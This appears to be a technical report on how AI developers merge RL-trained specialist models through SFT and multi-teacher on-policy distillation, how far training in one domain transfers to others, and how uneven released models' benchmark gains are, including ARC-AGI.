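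| Model | Specialists | Domains named | How the developer combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6, plus writing and general questions | Mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding, agentic search | SFT on their outputs, then mixed RL |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | About 6 | Search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning, safety | Distillation on the student's rollouts |
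| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | Mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, as examples | Distillation on the student's rollouts |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than 10 | Software engineering, office work, search and terminal use, among others | Mixed RL, then two rounds of distillation on the student's rollouts |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 3 | STEM, as an example | SFT on their outputs, then more RL |

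OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published comparable recipes, so outsiders cannot tell whether their models combine specialists in any of these ways.

### Imitating the specialists' answers

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained every specialist from the same base model with large-scale RL. The specialists then generated training examples in their own domains, which DeepSeek used to train the final model with SFT. It then trained that model with RL for thousands of steps on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together. DeepSeek reports that models trained on the specialists' examples scored only slightly below the specialists and that the further RL effectively closed the gap, but it gives no table of specialists' scores with that claim.

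DeepSeek publishes scores for V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model trained only on reasoning data. It beat V3.2, the combined model, on all eight benchmarks in the comparison, including AIME 2025 (96.0% against 93.1%) and LiveCodeBench (88.7% against 83.3%). But DeepSeek also relaxed Speciale's penalty for long answers, so the extra reasoning, rather than any harm from combining skills, could account for much of the gap. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, Speciale used an average of 45,000 tokens to score 84.5%, while V3.2 used 27,000 to score 78.3%.

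Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 in a similar way. According to Interconnects, it ran three specialist RL "climbs", used SFT on the resulting solutions to combine them in one model, and then ran a final climb. The only example of a specialist climb in that summary, which was adapted from slides made with AI assistance, is STEM. The "code-heavy agentic climb" that Microsoft AI describes may be another of the three.

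A known weakness of SFT on specialists' answers is that the student learns to continue text that a specialist wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake that the specialist would not have made, its training examples may not show how to recover. RL after SFT can partly correct this, because the student is then trained on its own attempts.

### Learning from several teachers

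Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA use a different method for their 2026 models, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts at tasks. For each task, the laboratory uses the specialist for that domain as the teacher. At each position in the student's attempt, the teacher calculates the probability of each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

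The usual measure of the distance between them is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(*S* ‖ *T*) = Σ *S*(*v*) × ln(*S*(*v*) / *T*(*v*))

*S*(*v*) and *T*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v* after the same text, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when their probabilities match exactly. DeepSeek weights the divergence for each teacher and adds them up.

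Suppose an agent has just edited a file, and only two next tokens are possible. One begins a command to run the tests and the other submits the work. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Most of the divergence comes from submitting, which the student chooses four times as often as the teacher would.

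Xiaomi and NVIDIA use the token the student chose to estimate the divergence, with ln(*T*/*S*) replacing GRPO's advantage. If the student runs the tests, that choice gets ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ +0.41 and becomes more likely. If it submits, that choice gets ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39 and becomes less likely. The average signal over the student's choices is −0.31, which is the divergence with its sign reversed.

Unlike GRPO, distillation gives each token its own signal from the teacher, even if every attempt at a task fails. This may be why NVIDIA needed only one rollout per task for distillation and found no benefit from more, after using 16 per task in its mixed RL.

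An estimate from a single token is noisy. In this example it is either +0.41 or −1.39, rather than −0.31. DeepSeek therefore calculates the whole sum over a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and says this makes training more stable. *MOPD* reports similar results from the one-token estimate and from a version that uses only the most likely tokens, so the extra calculation may not always be worthwhile.

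Developers also vary the formula. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model with four teachers, swaps the student and teacher in the formula to get the forward divergence, which is about 0.23 nats in the same example. The forward divergence penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher favours. Xiaomi adds an ordinary RL advantage to the teacher's signal, so the student can also learn from successful outputs that its teacher would have given low probability.

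The method spread quickly, although sources disagree about which models use it. *MOPD-Router* (2026) counts GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them, but Interconnects describes GLM-5's training as a sequence of RL stages with distillation between them.

### What the combined model loses

Xiaomi published a table comparing the student, before and after distillation, with the best teacher on each benchmark. "Self" means that the best teacher was the student itself before distillation.

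| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
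| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 84.7 | 84.7 (self) | 84.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 (self) | 84.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.2 | 21.2 (self) | 22.1 |
| Arena-Hard (hard prompts) | 50.0 | 50.0 (self) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (self) | 86.2 |

In mathematics and programming, the student matched its teachers or did slightly better. The 0.8-point shortfall on SWE-bench Verified is only four tasks out of 500 and could easily be due to chance. But the student kept less than a third of the specialist's 9.2-point gain on BrowseComp, and it was worse at creative writing after distillation than before. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is therefore too strong.

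The BrowseComp result may be related to how Xiaomi trained that teacher, which was the only one in the table to come from SFT instead of RL. *MOPD* finds that training is stable only if the teachers share the student's origin, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that results suffer when a teacher's probabilities differ too much from the student's. An SFT model may have moved further from the student than a copy trained by RL. Xiaomi did not test this explanation, and a result on one benchmark is not enough to establish it.

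Distillation can also improve some skills at the expense of others. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used four specialists for a later model, giving 30% of the training to alignment and 20% each to using tools on images, reasoning about images, and reasoning about video. Scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined as training continued. Stopping early protects those scores but gives up gains on other benchmarks, so a developer deciding when to stop is also choosing which skills to favor. DeepSeek makes a similar choice when it sets each specialist's weight, typically according to that specialist's importance.

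The remaining 10% of NVIDIA's training went to "self-anchor", in which the student acts as its own teacher. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same method in Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5, where a frozen copy of the student keeps it from drifting on tasks that the other teachers perform poorly on.

### Skills that no specialist covers

Dividing the work by domain could leave some skills unimproved because no team is responsible for them. This is an inference that none of these reports tests. Suppose a laboratory has teams for mathematics, coding, search and office work, but none for editing long manuscripts. Nobody buys editing tasks or writes a grader for them, so the laboratory has no editing specialist when it combines its models. The student's editing then improves only if what it learns from the other teachers also helps with editing.

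A frozen copy of the student can protect a skill that no specialist teacher covers, but it cannot raise that skill above its starting level. At the start of distillation, the copy gives every token the same probability as the student, so *T*/*S* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the student learns nothing. Once other training has changed the student, the copy pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour. Even with more than ten teachers, NVIDIA had areas that its specialists did not cover, and it used an earlier version of Nemotron 3 Ultra in this way for those areas.

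Xiaomi's table loosely fits the inference. On the six benchmarks where a specialist was better than the student, the student gained between 2.9 and 7.5 points. On the five where none was better, the student's results ranged from a 3.9-point loss to a 4.1-point gain. Xiaomi may still have tried to improve those five, since it also trained for general reasoning and helpfulness, and training a specialist may have failed to raise the scores. The 4.1-point gain on hard prompts also shows that a score can rise without a better specialist to learn from.

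A benchmark can determine which skills get a specialist. NVIDIA built its office-work teacher for "the types of tasks measured by the GDPval benchmark", OpenAI's test of professional work. It looked for training tasks with the same structure, in which the model reads reference files and produces a spreadsheet or report for a judge to assess. A stronger model then generated complete attempts for the teacher to learn from.

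## Does training on one kind of task improve others?

Targeted training can make a model uneven only if transfer, the improvement on kinds of task it did not train on, is limited. If transfer were complete, a model that practised only bug fixing would improve just as much at law, translation and spreadsheets, and it would not matter which benchmarks a laboratory trained towards. The BETR experiments found limited transfer in pre-training, where choosing documents to match one set of benchmarks improved results less on others. Experiments with RL give more mixed results, partly because they start from different models.

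### Measuring transfer

A simple measure is the transfer ratio, which divides the gain in an untrained domain by the gain in the trained one:

*T* = gain in the untrained domain / gain in the trained domain

Suppose a model scores 40% on both bug fixing and spreadsheet tasks. After training on bug fixing, it scores 70% on bug fixing and 46% on spreadsheets, so *T* = 6/30 = 0.2. The scores now differ by 24 points, which is (1 − *T*) × 30. If *T* were 1, there would be no gap. A negative *T* means that training on one skill made the model worse at the other. Even when *T* is low, the developer could avoid a gap by also training on spreadsheets.

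*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on mathematics. The model's average score rose by 6.47 points on mathematical benchmarks and by 1.41 points on benchmarks of coding, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking, so *T*, the ratio of the second gain to the first, is about 0.22.

That average combines large gains with large losses. The model's score on MedQA, a set of medical questions, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. The MedQA gain probably came from learning to work through a question and give the answer in a form the grader accepts, since mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model that much medicine. A transfer ratio can therefore include gains from format as well as gains in skill.

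### What mathematics training does for other skills

Mathematics is the usual test case because it is easy to train on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same mathematics problems to train one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning (RL) and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model.

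The table gives gains in points and the ratios that follow from them, along with the results from Hu and Zhu's team.

| Model and training | Gain in mathematics | Other tasks | Gain on them | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, RL | 26.2 | Science, coding, planning, medicine | 20.8 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 14B, RL | 26.2 | The same without planning | 9.5 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 14B, RL | 26.2 | Conversation, instructions and other tasks needing little reasoning | 7.6 | 0.29 |
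| Qwen 14B, SFT | 22.1 | Science, coding, planning, medicine | 15.2 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 14B, SFT | 22.1 | The same without planning | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 14B, SFT | 22.1 | Conversation, instructions and other tasks needing little reasoning | −24.5 | −1.11 |
| Llama 3B, RL | 6.5 | Everything outside mathematics | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, RL | 3.1 | Everything outside mathematics | −1.8 | −0.58 |

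One planning benchmark, ACPBench, accounts for most of the apparent transfer to other reasoning tasks. The base model scored 10.7% on it, the RL model 65.4% and the SFT model 68.6%. A third trained copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, gained only 4.6 points in mathematics but reached 69.3% on ACPBench. Three such different models are unlikely to have learned the same amount about planning. The base model may have failed for a simpler reason that any of the training methods would fix, such as the form of its answers.

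The ratio becomes unstable when the gain in the trained domain is small, as it was for the third copy. Huan and colleagues, who average proportional gains in their version of the ratio, measured that copy's transfer to other reasoning tasks at 742%.

The contrast between RL and SFT is clearer on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The base model scored 69.2%, compared with 70.0% after RL and 42.3% after SFT on reasoned solutions. Both methods had produced similar gains in mathematics, but SFT weakened other abilities.

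One likely reason is that SFT also passed on habits of the larger model that were unrelated to solving the problem. Huan's team compared each model's token probabilities with those of the base model and found much smaller changes after RL than after SFT. Many of the words whose ranking changed most after RL were logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while SFT also shifted many words irrelevant to the task.

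The team found the same pattern when it tested more than 20 released models, although those models also differed in their training data. Laboratories do not usually run SFT on mathematics alone, and mixing in general examples may prevent some of the loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence about narrow SFT than about how DeepSeek or Microsoft AI combines specialists.

### Six domains compared

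Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader experiment on which domains benefit from training on others, reported in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built a dataset called Guru, with 92,000 examples from mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The simulation tasks ask a model to predict a program's output, or infer its input, without running it. The logic tasks include grid puzzles, such as working out which person owns a zebra.

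The team drew 3,000 examples from each domain and trained Qwen base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one domain at a time. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved readily even when the model trained on another domain. Performance on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on those domains. The larger model showed much the same pattern, with slightly more transfer to tables.

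Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the benchmarks and the training data. Easier benchmarks such as HumanEval and MATH500 gained from training in other domains, while harder ones in the same fields, such as LiveCodeBench and AIME 2024, gained much less. When the team replaced its ordinary mathematics data with a harder selection, the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 was 21.7% instead of 15.8%, but its score on HumanEval was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. Filtering training tasks for difficulty, which is standard practice, may therefore improve the target benchmark score but reduce transfer.

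The Guru team also trained a 7B model on the full dataset and compared it with models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics from the same base model.

| Benchmark | Guru 7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | SimpleRL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 82.6 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 16.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

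The two mathematics models scored higher than Guru on MATH500 and lower on the other three benchmarks. Their training also differed from Guru's in other ways, and Guru's training data included the same kind of puzzles as the zebra test. Still, the puzzle scores show that a model can become good at mathematics and remain almost unable to solve another kind of problem that requires exact, step-by-step logic.

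### Why the experiments disagree

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-based reasoning. None improved significantly on the tasks outside its own domain taken together. But the mathematics copy's unweighted average score rose by 1.8 points in coding, against 2.9 in mathematics, so *T* for coding was about 0.6. Its average across medicine, law, finance and fact-checking fell by 1.4 points, which gives a *T* of about −0.5. Nearly all of that fall came from one financial benchmark, where the score dropped from 52.0% to 44.7%.

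Like Guru, the study found that training on mathematics helps with code and that transfer to less similar tasks is unreliable. The two teams explain this differently. Hu's team argues that skills transfer between tasks whose solutions involve similar steps. They had GPT-4o label the steps in another model's solutions, and the mix of steps in mathematics was closer to the mix in code than to the mix in knowledge-based tasks. The Guru team thinks RL draws out abilities the model already has from pre-training, so familiar domains improve whatever the training tasks are.

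Neither similar reasoning nor familiarity from pre-training explains both sets of results on its own. Logic puzzles and program simulation also require exact, step-by-step reasoning, but training on mathematics and code led to little improvement on them. Medicine and law are probably common in pre-training data, yet in Hu's main experiment, training on mathematics led to little improvement in either field. Transfer may require both familiarity and similar reasoning, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

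The studies differ most on whether RL in mathematics helps with tasks that need little reasoning. It helped in Huan's experiment, where *T* was 0.29. That team started from a base model, which had not yet learned to answer questions reliably. One conversational benchmark, on which the base model had scored 10%, accounted for 60% of the gain. Hu's 1.5B model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had probably made most of these easy gains before the experiment began. The Guru team also started from base models. It tried to limit the effect of these easy gains on its results by training until scores stopped rising and by repeating the experiment on the 32B model, which follows instructions better.

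Results on mixed training also conflict. In the Guru experiment, a model trained on all six domains generally matched models trained on a single domain. But the mixed run used 18,000 examples instead of 3,000, so it kept all the examples from each domain and did more training. Hu's team kept the total at about 40,000 examples, so each domain had only a third as many. Its mixed model gained 1.9 points in coding but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 in knowledge-based tasks.

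The reported loss in mathematics is doubtful. It depends on MATH500, where the mixed model scored 66.0% and the model it started from scored 84.2%. A follow-up run trained only on mathematics scored 72.6% after one pass through the data, although the original mathematics run had scored 87.1%. The team may have tested the later models under different conditions.

Hu's team also compared 18 released models with the models they were made from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains their RL data covered and fell by 3.2 in other domains. These averages deserve little weight because several starting models could barely answer the questions. One starting model scored 0.5% on MBPP, and the model made from it scored 76.8%.

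### Training in many environments

Laboratories now train agents on many kinds of task, so experiments that train on a single domain may understate how much transfer laboratories get. DeepSeek tested this on V3.2. A language model created 1,827 small environments, each with its own data, tools and program for checking answers. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel, restaurant or attraction, within spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel.

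DeepSeek then ran RL on these tasks alone, starting from a version of V3.2 that had only been through SFT. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports substantial improvements on τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were absent from the RL training. An experimental model that had received RL only in search and coding environments did not improve on these benchmarks.

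This is some of the best public evidence on transfer in a large model. Training on many invented tools helped the model use unfamiliar ones, but training on search and coding did not. The two models did not come from matched runs, so other differences between the runs may have contributed to the result. The invented environments also resemble the benchmarks in form, since both require the model to call functions and combine the results. In the full V3.2 recipe, the tasks with invented tools were about 5% of some 85,000 agent tasks, and search and coding made up most of the rest.

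*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of task variety from that of more data. The team wrote 400 environments, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral, that can each generate unlimited problems. When the model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems in an environment, the program makes them harder. The team set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others.

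Models trained on more environments did better on 50 environments not used in training. Since even one environment could supply endless problems, the improvement must come from variety rather than the amount of data. This is a fairly easy test of transfer because the test environments came from the same collection as the training ones. But training a 1.5B model on all 400 environments also raised its average score on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. That model had stopped improving on its original data, and continuing to train on that data added only 0.49 points while using more than three times the compute.

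Training with too little variety can make a model worse at other tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes synthetic environments in which an agent uses tools to read and change a database. Training in ten of them made the model much worse on outside benchmarks, training in 100 made it substantially better, and training in 526 improved it further. The full collection has about ten tasks per environment, so the larger sets probably also contained more tasks, and variety may not explain the whole difference.

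It is unclear how soon adding environments stops helping. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because scores on a function-calling benchmark rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second should produce a smaller gain even if each environment were equally useful. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such studies, concludes that gains level off quickly if the new environments are too similar to the old ones.

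Developers can also get more variety from the environments they have by combining them. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joins environments automatically when the output of one can serve as the input of another. Training on combinations built from 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. This could reduce the number of environments a laboratory needs to buy, though the method requires inputs and outputs simple enough to fit together.

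### Which kinds of variety help

The number of environments is a crude measure of variety, because a hundred shopping sites may teach less than ten different kinds of software. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares training robots on one object in eight scenes with training them on eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scenes helped more with unseen scenes, by 6.6 points, and varying the objects helped more with unseen objects, by 9.4 points. Robot control differs greatly from language tasks, but the result suggests that variety should not be treated as a single quantity.

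*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 synthetic coding problems, spread over four kinds of exercise, with training it on 25,000 real contest problems. The model did better on mathematics benchmarks after training on the synthetic set, though neither set targeted mathematics. It was also more likely to solve a LiveCodeBench problem at least once in ten attempts.

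Most of these studies use the same harness throughout training. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that developers should vary it too. An agent trained with only one set of tools and prompts may learn habits that suit that harness, and then do worse in a customer's harness.

Training in a realistic environment does not necessarily teach skills that carry over to others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Llama model by RL in one of four text environments (a shopping site, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. In early runs, scores rose in the training environment and fell in the others. This fits Sutskever's complaint that models do well on evaluations but disappoint in use.

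Liu and colleagues found that training a model on Sokoban, a puzzle game, preserved more of its ability on science laboratory tasks than training on household tasks did, even though household tasks look far more like laboratory work. Transfer was better from environments that present a lot of information and require longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish this by correlation, so they also tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the model's input. This consistently improved its results in the other environments. They did not run a similar test of planning.

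If larger models behave the same way, a laboratory that pays for a faithful copy of Slack may mostly be buying better performance in Slack. That could be worth the money if its customers use Slack, but some cheap puzzles could be better value for improving general skill.

The team also found that midtraining, the stage before RL, influences which skills a model keeps. Performance stayed stable in domains included in midtraining, even when later RL covered something else, but dropped sharply in domains left out. RL across more than one environment can avoid this loss. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports consistently strong results from training on a mix of environments, and finds that training in one environment after another can improve new skills without losing the earlier ones.

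### What may hold for the largest models

Most of these experiments use models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and there is little evidence on how size affects transfer. Hu's team concludes from pairs of released models that larger ones do not transfer better, but some pairs had different base models and others had starting scores near zero. Guru's comparison of 7B and 32B models is better controlled, although both are small compared with commercial models.

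The training is also brief. Guru's single-domain runs used 3,000 examples, whereas DeepSeek reports that its RL budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. Longer training could reduce transfer. In Hu's experiment on mathematics, the gap between trained and untrained domains grew during the first pass through the data and then levelled off. But large laboratories train on many domains at once, and the studies of varied environments suggest this protects other skills.

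DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, a version of its large V3.2 model, only on reasoning data. It reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics "without targeted training". But its training included a great deal of mathematics and programming, which are closely related to the skills the olympiad tests, so the result provides little evidence about how the training affects other work, such as legal work.

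An "untrained" domain in these experiments is one that the RL data left out, but pre-training may have covered it thoroughly. What looks like transfer may therefore be an existing ability that became easier to use. The Guru team found signs of this in competition mathematics, where the 7B base model caught up with its RL-trained version when both had 64 attempts at each problem. RL on zebra puzzles, which probably appear less often in pre-training data, increased the share of those puzzles that the model could solve even when it had many attempts.

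The transfer ratio for a commercial model is hard to predict. Its pre-training covers more subjects, so more of them could improve when it trains on something else. But earlier rounds of RL may already have drawn out much of that ability, and the remaining skills may improve only with their own training tasks. A laboratory could find out which effect is larger by leaving one whole domain out of a full-scale training run.

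## How uneven are the gains of released models?

A model that scores 75% on a coding benchmark and 40% on a legal one may be equally good at both, because the legal benchmark may be harder. To measure unevenness, one can predict the model's score on each benchmark from its overall ability, then compare that with its actual score. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. A large positive residual is a spike, and a large negative one indicates a skill that lags behind the model's overall ability.

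### Measuring a spike

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly the score rises with capability. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from solving a few of them to solving most.

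The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and calculated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit those scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. The resulting scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Solving the formula for *C* turns a residual into index points:

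residual = [ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))] / *α*

Here *s* is the actual score and *p* the predicted one. With an illustrative slope of 0.15, a model that scores 75% where the curve predicted 50% has a residual of ln(3)/0.15, or about 7 index points. If the best models gain 15 index points a year, this model performs on the benchmark like one from half a year later. The same difference in score produces a larger residual near the top of the scale than in the middle. A model that scores 95% instead of a predicted 90% has a residual of about 5 index points.

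A single number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images.

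Errors in the index carry over into the residuals. Epoch puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 161, with a 90% interval from about 159 to 164. Where the curve predicts a score of 50%, that interval alone allows predictions from 41% to 62%. The residuals also depend on which benchmarks make up the index. If most of them test mathematics and coding, a laboratory that improves those two skills raises its model's index, and the model then appears to lag at everything else. Unless the analyst leaves the benchmark being predicted out of the index, an unusually high score on it also raises the prediction, so the residual understates how unusual the score is.

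### Steady progress can look sudden

An S-shaped curve produces sharp rises in score even when capability grows at a steady pace. The table shows the predicted scores of the best models on a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, if their capability grows by 15 points every year.

| Time | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Start | 10% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 51% |
| 18 months | 76% |
| 24 months | 91% |

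The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 × ln(9)/0.15 ≈ 29 index points, or just under two years. In the middle, scores rise by about 26 percentage points in six months. Capability grows no faster in those months than before, so the rapid rise is not proof of a breakthrough or of targeted training. On a benchmark with twice the slope, the same climb takes about a year. Epoch AI likewise expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly.

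New benchmarks are especially likely to mislead. While nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little information about where the curve will start to rise, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty at this stage. When it does, the first models to do well will score higher than predicted even if their developers did nothing special to target the benchmark.

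A sudden rise by itself is therefore weak evidence of targeting. Better evidence comes from models with about the same overall capability but different strengths.

### One large factor and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looks for such differences across many benchmarks at once. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

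The first component accounted for about half of the variation. It gave positive weights of similar size to all the main benchmarks, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. The second component, which contrasted two groups of benchmarks, was much smaller and only borderline significant.

| Benchmark | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (office tasks) | 0.42 |
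| OSUniverse (computer use) | 0.37 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game) | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | −0.26 |
| VPCT (physics questions about images) | −0.28 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its overall level suggests. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI.

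The analysis describes two ways that one large factor could arise. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness slightly favours the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch regards this as fairly weak evidence.

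The first component may also look larger because the models were released over several years. Epoch AI warns, in discussing correlations between benchmarks, that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Any two skills that both improved over the period will therefore appear related. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which could strengthen any pattern the models already share. In a separate calculation over 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap suggests that differences between fields are small compared with differences between generations of models.

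The best score on the index has risen steadily. Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, finds that it has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The best score rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Thirteen models set records in that period, and none was much more than two points from a straight-line trend.

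We would expect this steadiness if a single ability were growing at a constant rate, but also if laboratories kept adding training data for whichever skills had fallen behind. An average over dozens of benchmarks can rise in a straight line even when the individual scores jump at different times.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure how well AI systems adapt to tasks they have not seen before. In the first two versions, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge and the organisers keep test tasks private, so these benchmarks should be among the hardest to train towards.

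For years language models hardly improved on the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, or about 300 of its 400 tasks. The rules allow this, as the set is meant for training, and OpenAI staff described the tasks as a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But ARC Prize had no version of the model trained without them to test, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they contributed to the score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium reasoning effort. This drop doesn't show how much the tasks contributed either,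 because both the model and the amount of computation had changed.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, kept the format but made the rules harder to infer. The released o3 scored no more than 3%. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system from the company Poetiq, in which Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refines its solutions, had reached 54%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% in July 2026.

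Epoch's index rose by 14.5 points between o3 and Claude Opus 5. With a slope of 0.15, the ARC-AGI-2 score should have risen from 3% to about 21%. It rose to 90%, which would take a slope of about 0.39. The slope could be that steep because the puzzles closely resemble one another, but training on similar puzzles would also explain the higher score.

ARC Prize believes such training took place. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the third version, explains how a developer can do well on private tasks without having seen any of them. If the public and private tasks are very similar, the developer can train on an enormous number of tasks like the public ones, possibly produced by a program, and almost any private task will closely resemble some of them. The paper says this happened with the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".

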